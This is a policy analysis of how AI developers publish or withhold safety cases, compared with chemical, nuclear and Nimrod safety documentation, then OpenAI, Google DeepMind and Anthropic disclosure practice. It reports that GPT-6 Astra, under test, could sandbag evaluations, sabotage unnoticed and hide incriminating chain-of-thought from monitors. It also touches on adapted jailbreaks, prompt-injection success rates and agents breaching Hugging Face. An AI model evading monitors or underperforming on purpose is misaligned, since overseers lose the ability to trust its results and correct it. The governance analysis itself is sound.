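In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and the public after the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. AI developers could handle much of what they withhold about safeguards the same way. Anthropic, for example, closed the contractor gap in April 2026 and described it in August, giving the dates, the number of people affected and the cause. By then the description was of little use to an attacker. Anthropic said that it published partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps, which they could not have done if it had kept quiet.

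Delayed publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its record. If the safety case assumes repairs within a month, they can check that assumption against a dated list of past breaches. A reader of the invented example could use such a list to roughly estimate *p* for the previous year, though not for the current one.

A delay gives only limited protection, because retraining a classifier against one attack doesn't remove the weakness as completely as correcting a line of code does. Anthropic's experiment reduced the success rate of similar attacks to about one in 200, and the company says the method works less well against new types of attack. Someone may therefore be able to adapt a published jailbreak so that it still works, or so that it works on another company's model. Fixes can also be lost when a developer trains a new model, which is why OpenAI retested GPT-6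 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A careful publisher would describe the type of failure, leave out the working attack, and warn other developers first.

Delay alone does not make the biological information safe to publish. After repairing a safeguard, a developer still could not safely publish what the model told an attacker who got past it. The developer's list of the most worrying pathways would also remain unsafe to release unless someone developed a treatment or other defence that made them less worrying. Even if the developer eventually published every breach and repair, the threat model would have to remain with a small number of specialists.

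## Chemical plants, nuclear sites and the Nimrod aircraft: earlier divisions between public and confidential

Chemical companies, nuclear engineers and armed forces wrote confidential safety documents long before AI developers did, and they too had to decide who could read them. Several of those decisions are old enough that their results are on record.

### Worst-case scenarios at American chemical plants

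Under the US Clean Air Act, a site that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must send a Risk Management Plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan covers past accidents, prevention measures and emergency arrangements. It also estimates how far a toxic cloud might travel beyond the site if a chemical escaped, including in the worst case, and how many people live within that distance.

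Congress originally intended the public to see all of this. EPA believed that regulation alone would not make plants safe, and that people who knew about a local hazard would press companies and officials to reduce it. More than 15,000 sites had to submit plans, according to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), and EPA designed an electronic form so that it could put the plans online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for American plants to attack. EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but anyone could still have requested the electronic files under freedom of information law and posted them elsewhere.

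The U.S. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) blocked such requests for a year. Before writing permanent rules, the government had to assess how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism, and how strongly disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. In the Seoul commitment, AI companies agreed to strike a similar balance over trade secrets, but nobody is required to study the benefits of disclosure.

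The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the danger was real. The main risk it identified was that terrorists could use the data to compare 15,000 sites and choose a target, which it called "one-stop shopping". The list of biological pathways behind an AI safety case raises the same problem. The assessment also argued that people would be less likely to seek the information for a crime if they could not get it anonymously, which ruled out publishing it on the internet.

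The assessment of benefits concluded that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. EPA could not measure this effect directly because the public had not yet seen the scenarios, so it relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' emissions. Plants that the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than other plants in the same industry. Critics replied that the inventory covered real emissions, whereas the scenarios were hypothetical, and that costs and other regulations could explain the cuts. Heavy polluters may also have had more room to improve, although EPA found the same pattern among plants with fairly low emissions and bad publicity. Neither assessment quantified the risk or the benefit, and the two agencies said that hardly any data existed for doing so.

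### The reading rooms

The rules that followed in August 2000 let the public read the scenarios on paper. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* requires at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Anyone with official photo identification can read the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, anywhere in the country. People who show where they live or work can also read those for every site in their local emergency planning district, and for any site outside the district that could affect it. Visitors sign in, and may take notes but not make copies.

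At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to read 15,000 plans. The limit makes it very hard to compare targets but still lets residents read about a nearby plant. It does much less to stop somebody who has already chosen a target. That would be a serious weakness in a reading room for AI safety cases, because a visitor could describe a flaw in a classifier in one page of notes.

EPA must also run an online service that tells people whether an accident at one of these sites might affect a particular address, without giving them the whole database. Some technical details from the scenarios can go online too, such as the assumed wind speed and the safety systems that the company expected to limit the release. The two agencies judged that descriptions of these systems would help residents discuss safety with a company and would be of little use to terrorists, whereas AI developers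 closely guard descriptions of their safeguards.

The law restricts the format of the information as much as the facts. A local official can tell the public what a scenario contains, aloud or in writing, but cannot let people take away copies of the scenario sections of the plan or EPA's database. An official who wilfully breaks the rules can be fined but not imprisoned. The restrictions no longer apply to scenarios that a company has published itself. Congress also told EPA to give the data to qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, provided they did not pass it on. Most of the companies had to hold a public meeting to explain what their plans meant for the area.

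The reading rooms are inconvenient. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, a guide updated in November 2025, lists none in thirteen states, including Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia. Many of the rooms require an appointment, and visitors must say several days ahead which plants they want to read about so that staff can print the papers. EPA acknowledges in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that even large states have few rooms and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. It still considers it necessary to restrict access to the scenarios.

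### Access to the rest of the plan

The 1999 law restricts only the scenarios, but the public has often struggled to see the rest of the plans too. In 2017 EPA required companies to give basic hazard information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, arguing that collecting scattered public facts in one place could expose a plant's vulnerabilities. In 2024 it restored a version for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site, because 90% of worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance.

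In 2019 EPA relied on a forecast, the Justice Department's assessment from 2000. In 2024 it instead cited studies finding that access to information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and that the industries now in the programme had suffered no such attacks since the 1970s. These findings are reassuring, but they can't show what would have happened if the scenarios had been online, because the government restricted access to them for much of that time.

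EPA also launched a website in March 2024 with most of the data that the law leaves unrestricted. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reports that EPA took the site down in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists demanded it. Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA, argued that the 2024 rule had made plants more vulnerable to attack. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters replied in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that restoring online access would save lives.

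In February 2026 EPA proposed replacing companies' duty to answer requests, a duty it expected to cost them about $12.8 million a year, with the website. The site would list each plant's chemicals, accident history and emergency information, but it would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name. In the same document, EPA makes a good argument for having the website, which is that the Toxics Release Inventory has shown such information can be easy to find without adding to security risks. But EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the site as offline in July 2026, and the new rule was still a proposal that November, according to The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026).

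Access to the scenarios, which Congress addressed by statute, has changed little since 2000, while access to the less sensitive material depends on EPA's rules and has changed under each of the last four administrations.

### British major-hazard sites

Britain first required safety cases in major-accident regulations of 1984, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes. Their current successor is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, or COMAH. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, called upper-tier sites, must send a safety report to a joint authority of a safety regulator and an environmental regulator. The report describes the major accidents that could happen, how likely and how serious they are, and how the company prevents them.

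Under COMAH, the authority publishes some information about every site without anyone having to ask for it: the operator's name, a simple explanation of what happens there, the dangerous substances or their hazards, how people will be warned, and the date of the last inspection visit. For upper-tier sites, it also publishes a summary of the main types of accident and the measures to control them. Operators of these sites must also regularly tell people nearby what to do in an accident.

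Anyone can ask for the full safety report. Under the EU directive on which Britain based COMAH, an authority with good reason to withhold part of a report should provide an edited version, such as a non-technical summary. British authorities handle requests under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which require them to presume in favour of disclosure. An authority can refuse if disclosure would harm national security, public safety or legitimate commercial confidentiality, and the public interest in refusing outweighs the public interest in disclosing. A company can't use commercial confidentiality to keep its emissions secret.

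These grounds are close to the ones in Anthropic's redaction policy. The main difference is who applies them. A chemical company can argue for secrecy, but a public authority makes the decision, and someone who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. An AI developer decides for itself what to redact from a document it publishes voluntarily, and readers have nobody to appeal to.

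### Reactor designs

British nuclear regulators examine new reactor designs in a process called the Generic Design Assessment, before a company has permission to build one at a particular site. The designer gives the regulators a full safety case and publishes a version online with security-sensitive and commercially confidential material removed. Anyone can send the designer comments, and the regulators see both the comments and the replies. The regulators also publish reports on their findings, so the public can read the judgement of people who have seen the removed material.

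The French-designed EPR reactor shows how much a regulator can disclose this way. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators announced that the original design did not keep safety systems separate enough from everyday controls. A safety system is supposed to take over when the controls fail, so the two must not fail together. People could understand the problem without seeing a wiring diagram, and the announcement gave a saboteur very little useful information. The designers changed the system and, for Britain, added a backup that did not depend on computers.

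When the regulators gave the EPR interim approval in December 2011, they listed 31 issues that the designers still had to resolve. They gave full approval a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI published no count of unresolved issues after the government tested their safeguards. The EPR list suggests that a regulator can publish the number and subjects of unresolved issues while keeping the sensitive engineering confidential.

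### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed pipe that carried very hot air. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he devoted much of his inquiry to the aircraft's safety case.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written most of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In principle, this was a reasonable system of confidential review, with an expert author, a customer who could reject the work, and an outside reader. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

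BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Nobody had properly assessed hazard H73, which covered the fire risk from the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave found that when the company handed over the work, it deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

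The people involved largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The ministry was also under pressure to reorganise and save money. In a chapter of the review that the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA has posted online, Haddon-Cave wrote that safety was no longer the top priority.

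Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases had similar faults. They were too long and hard to understand, and contractors wrote them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Audits checked whether a team had followed the process, but not whether its conclusions were right. He also objected that the people writing them assumed from the start that an aircraft was safe and then collected support for that belief. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" and make them short enough for people to use. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* covers his criticisms and his 90 recommendations.

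An AI developer could easily make that last mistake, since its staff write a safety case when the company hopes to release a model. Buhl and colleagues' presumption that the system is unsafe is meant to counter this, but it only works if the intended readers actually read the safety case.

### Whether publication would have helped

The Nimrod is strong evidence that a confidential safety document can be unreliable even after an outside body has approved it. It is less clear that publication would have saved the aircraft. A member of the public could not have assessed the fuel system, and the ministry had good reason not to publish a military aircraft's weak points. But a person with no engineering knowledge could see that a safety case with 70% of its hazards open or unclassified is unfinished. If the ministry had published only the percentages of open and unclassified hazards, a journalist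 or a member of Parliament could have asked about them. The ministry could also have shown much more of the safety case to the crews and mechanics, who knew the aircraft best, without making it public.

Defenders of confidential review can reply that secrecy did not cause the failure. QinetiQ had access to the reports and didn't read them. Its role was unclear, and it was advising the project team whose work it was supposed to question. A competent and independent reviewer would have found the gaps even though the reports were confidential, and publishing them would not have helped if nobody had read them. The government's response followed this reasoning. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records plans for a new military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management, but does not mention publishing safety cases.

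This reply is largely right about the cause, but outsiders could not have known that QinetiQ's review was poor until 14 people had died and an inquiry had obtained the documents. Confidential review may well be enough to find a fault, but the public needs some evidence that the review took place. A reviewer can provide this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing what it read, how long it spent, who paid it, which questions remain open and whether it was free to object. British nuclear regulators already publish much of this information for reactor designs.

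### Limits of the comparison

Engineers have had a long time to agree on standards for equipment such as storage tanks and pressure vessels. An outsider can therefore learn quite a lot from a company's short statement that a tank meets a named standard. AI developers have no settled standard for how long a red team must fail before a safeguard counts as strong, or for how closely a test must resemble a real attack. Readers of an AI safety case could therefore learn very little from a summary that would be adequate for a chemical plant.

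British inspectors can also act on what they read in confidence. Under COMAH they can enter a site, demand documents and stop operations if the safety measures are seriously deficient. Nobody can build or run a nuclear power station without a licence. These powers give some assurance to people who will never see the full safety report. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require developers to report on their models, but not to get a regulator's approval before releasing them.

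But legal powers don't guarantee careful reading. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose food safety plan contained false statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. The plan also ignored the handling of bought-in products, which later caused an outbreak of disease. Inspectors had visited the business but missed these faults.

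The American and British rules for chemical sites give extra access or information to people nearby, because an accident would hurt them. A misused AI model could harm people anywhere, so a developer can't pick out a small group who deserve to know more than everyone else.

Older industries also have more time for safety reviews. The Nimrod safety case took four years and concerned an aircraft that had been flying for decades, and British regulators spent about five years reviewing the EPR. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so its reviewers have to read quickly, which makes it easier to repeat the carelessness of the Nimrod review. But chemical companies have to keep some secrets for longer because their plants change slowly. A scenario from 2000 could still help someone attack a storage tank today, while a flaw in an AI classifier usually has to stay secret for a much shorter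 time.

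## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: public system cards drawn from internal reports

OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves which parts of their safety reports to withhold from the public, whereas British authorities make that decision for chemical companies. Staff at both AI companies assess what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work, and other people inside the company review their findings. Each company publishes some of this material in a system card, which Google calls a model card.

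### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one.

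Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. It tests a version that almost never refuses and has the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the tests leave this unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

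For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk and notes important limitations. Together, the two reports cover most of what Buhl and colleagues would put in a safety case. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

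The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

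### What OpenAI promises to publish

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked category, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive information. If the model is above a High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about the safeguards. It can redact or summarise any of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

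The words "such as" mean that intellectual property and safety are only examples, so the rule lets OpenAI cut or summarise material for other reasons. It also doesn't require OpenAI to show where it has done so. The Seoul commitment is stricter as written, because it makes companies weigh trade secrets against the benefit to society.

The list of what OpenAI will publish does not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or the assessment of remaining risk. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If the chief executive overruled the group, OpenAI could publish its reasons for releasing the model without mentioning that the group had disagreed.

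The framework is firmer about decisions to relax OpenAI's own requirements, which it allows if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

### The first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that a model called Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had come to this conclusion only the night before, so the public learned of it unusually quickly.

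The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced that it had introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and had paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Whether this amounts to the promised halt depends on whether the new controls meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judges. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had decided that the model did meet the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

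In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way and that the new monitoring increased the computing power needed by about 20%. OpenAI's November system card still used the High and Critical levels.

Outsiders also can't tell who now does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework doesn't resolve this, because it specifies who reviews the internal reports but not which team writes them.

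Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second public policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California law and as the public summary that the EU Code of Practice calls for. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, so readers need both to know what OpenAI has promised.

### Google DeepMind's framework and reports

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and the current one, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in April 2026. It centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes additional measures. Staff look for signs of these levels throughout a model's life and prepare mitigation plans in advance. The company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

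According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. The readers of this safety case are inside the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the new version an improvement overall, partly because of a higher security standard. But it describes the new section on governance as thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

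Google DeepMind says on its website that it publishes full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is meant to provide "essential information" on the model's limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The framework report that accompanied Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 explains the reasoning in more detail.

That report describes how Google DeepMind built its threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to find scenarios in which the AI model could give an attacker meaningful help. They then estimated the harm in each scenario. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain because historical data is scarce, and uses them mainly to prioritise scenarios.

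This is more than Anthropic disclosed in its table for Claude Opus 4, where a single line stated only that the details were internal. An outsider who knows the method can object, for instance, that expert surveys are a weak basis for estimating rare events. But the method alone can't show that the company picked the right scenarios.

When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the second version of the framework, it said it aimed to share information about unmitigated risks with governments "where it will facilitate the development of safe AI". The company would therefore also judge whether sharing the information was useful.

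### The evidence in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI puts nearly everything into one long document. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of release, has 70 pages before the chapter on preparedness. The table lists the four claims behind the case for Astra's safety and shows how the card's overview and its chapters on internal deployment and robustness support them.

| Claim | Data | Assertion |
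|---|---|---|
| The model resists attempts to misuse it | Refusal rates under fixed attacks and under attackers that adapt to its answers | Classifiers and other safeguards make a jailbreak much harder in normal use |
| The model behaves as its developers intend | About half as many serious flags as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Better training data and grading made the model better aligned |
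| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | Tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, including cases where it succeeded | Monitors alert people who can stop the work |
| The model is secure inside the company | None | OpenAI encrypts the model, restricts access, and paused work that broke the new rules |

The data vary in how much they prove. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content, such as a web page, compared with 96.23% for the earlier model. The failure rate fell from nearly 4% to about 0.2%, so about two in a thousand such attacks would still succeed. The result from the simulation of coding tasks is relative, and half as many flags as before is reassuring only if the earlier number was not very high. OpenAI also included evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so readers do not depend entirely on the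 company's own tests of how the model behaves.

Some of the published results weaken OpenAI's case. When the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor.

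A model that can hide its ability could make a capability test misleading. For such cases, the framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do and requiring the argument for the safeguards to hold even if the model tries to undermine them. That argument belongs in the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI has not promised to publish.

In the chapters on internal deployment and jailbreaks, OpenAI doesn't mark anything as withheld. It writes only that it plans to share more about its evaluations, monitoring and deployment practices in future. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI measured how well the classifiers work and kept the figures confidential, or has no such figures. When Anthropic blacks out a paragraph in a risk report, readers can at least see that something is missing.

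OpenAI keeps a log of changes to the system card. Within three weeks of the release, it had corrected health results that came from a misconfigured test, removed a chart it considered confusing, and added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

### Outside evidence on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the preparedness assessment near the front. It separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess the High biological level from those for the Critical level and lists others as informational only, which makes it easier to see which results affected the decision. It also has a section on threat modelling. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories.

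Keeping answers confidential can make a test more informative, apart from any protection it gives against attackers or competitors. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a test from the card that asks the model to predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Once the academics publish, OpenAI will need new questions but could release the old ones.

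Public evidence about the model includes both the card and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes tests of several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio found that an early version, with its external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. If the classifiers had later failed, as Anthropic's did on its contractor platforms, little else would have stopped the early version from helping.

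SecureBio published this account on 2 December, after OpenAI had fixed the problem, and it contains little that would help an attacker. It shows that a layer of protection failed before release and that OpenAI responded, but not what other testers found or which problems OpenAI knowingly accepted.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

A system card is of limited use if it is published after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised at the AI Seoul Summit to be open about its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

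Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It would also publish reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, with one coming soon. Under this policy, the timing of the fuller report depends on a product's commercial status. But a preview model can reach many people, and the label does not make it safer. Google later revised the card to call the March version "Experimental".

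An expert on AI governance called the card meagre. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was of similar length and drew similar criticism, while OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as the company's reasoning models were more advanced.

That argument is reasonable if the new model is less capable than one the company has already assessed, since another long report would add little. But outsiders can't confirm this without some test results, and a model that is less capable overall can still have a new weakness in its safeguards.

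Practice has improved since then, at least for the most prominent models. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the days it released the models, and Google DeepMind published a framework report with Gemini 3 Pro. But the companies still have much of the discretion they used in 2025. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and updates with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI could therefore give the same explanation for another model like GPT-4.1.

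### Scores for published frameworks

Several groups have tried to compare companies' safety policies systematically. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

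One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without giving a probability that would be low enough. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since chemical and nuclear engineers have far more accident data for setting such limits. Still, a company could state how much risk it will accept before anyone can measure precisely whether a model meets that limit.

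The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts assign the grades based on public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Companies can use the questionnaire to get credit for work they have not described elsewhere, but the experts mostly cannot verify the answers.

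Scores like these are useful for finding missing promises and pressuring companies to make them, but much less useful for judging how safe a company's models are. The text of OpenAI's framework was the same the day before and the day after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so a score based on that text would not have changed. The score would also have stayed the same if OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team that month.

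A score based on public documents can also be unfair to a careful company that publishes little. Google DeepMind would get the same marks for disclosure whether its internal safety cases were excellent or poor. Grading companies on the results they publish can instead penalize disclosure. OpenAI disclosed that Astra can evade its monitors, and an index that marked it down for this would reward a competitor that had never run the test or had not published the result. Scoring how faithfully a system card represents the internal reports behind it requires reading both.

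## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of the redactions

Since 2025, the nonprofit METR has read the full text of several of Anthropic's risk assessments and published its opinion of what the company kept out of the public versions. Anthropic also has written rules for when it may redact a risk report and when it must let an outsider read all of it, so the rules can be compared with a little over a year of practice.

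### The rules on redaction

Section 3.5 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, allows Anthropic to redact material from a risk report to comply with the law or a contract, protect intellectual property such as training methods, keep people from using the information to cause harm, or protect individuals' privacy. The permitted reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. OpenAI's framework gives it similar latitude, but Anthropic also promises to disclose that each redaction exists. It aims to add a brief justification, which it warns will often be very general.

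Until July, Anthropic promised in the policy to share the full report with every employee with regular security clearance. It now promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Anthropic says it made the change because some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

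This change affects outsiders too, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Two hundred readers is still a lot for a confidential safety document, though the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses the readers.

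The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

### When Anthropic must get an outside review

In section 3.6, Anthropic promises to "work toward" regular public reviews by outsiders. It calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. An outside review is mandatory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

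A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D). A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress speeds up dramatically, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

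"Dramatically" here means at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Anthropic illustrates this with a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. If that measure normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, making it 81-fold (9 × 9).

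Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that a model does not cross it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. AI could therefore do much of the company's research without any model counting as highly capable.

A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether a report meets this definition, and the wording suggests that any one of them can decide alone.

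This definition is sensible because it depends on whether readers can still form their own view, rather than on how much text is removed. But the review requirement covers only highly capable models, so Anthropic could remove most of a report on a model just below the threshold and have no duty to get a review unless the Trust asked for one. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a public or private review of any risk report.

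Critics disagree about how much such flexible promises are worth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. In a later article, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to be cautious if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. The research institute GovAI is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

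### What a reviewer sees and may publish

In a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights, so it can't withhold information just because it is sensitive. Anthropic can divide the sections between several reviewers, as long as at least one of them reads each section. It asks for a public commentary within 30 days.

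The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, sets out any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk. It also applies four tests to the redactions:

- *Scope*: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- *Balance*: whether Anthropic has weighed its own legitimate interests fairly against the public's need for openness.
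- *Materiality*: whether any redaction bears on a substantive disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic.

Whether a redaction is material matters most to readers who have only the public version. A company can have a good reason for withholding a passage on which its whole argument depends, and those readers need to know when it has done so. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information but is otherwise free to publish criticism of the report or of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

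### The pilot review of October 2025

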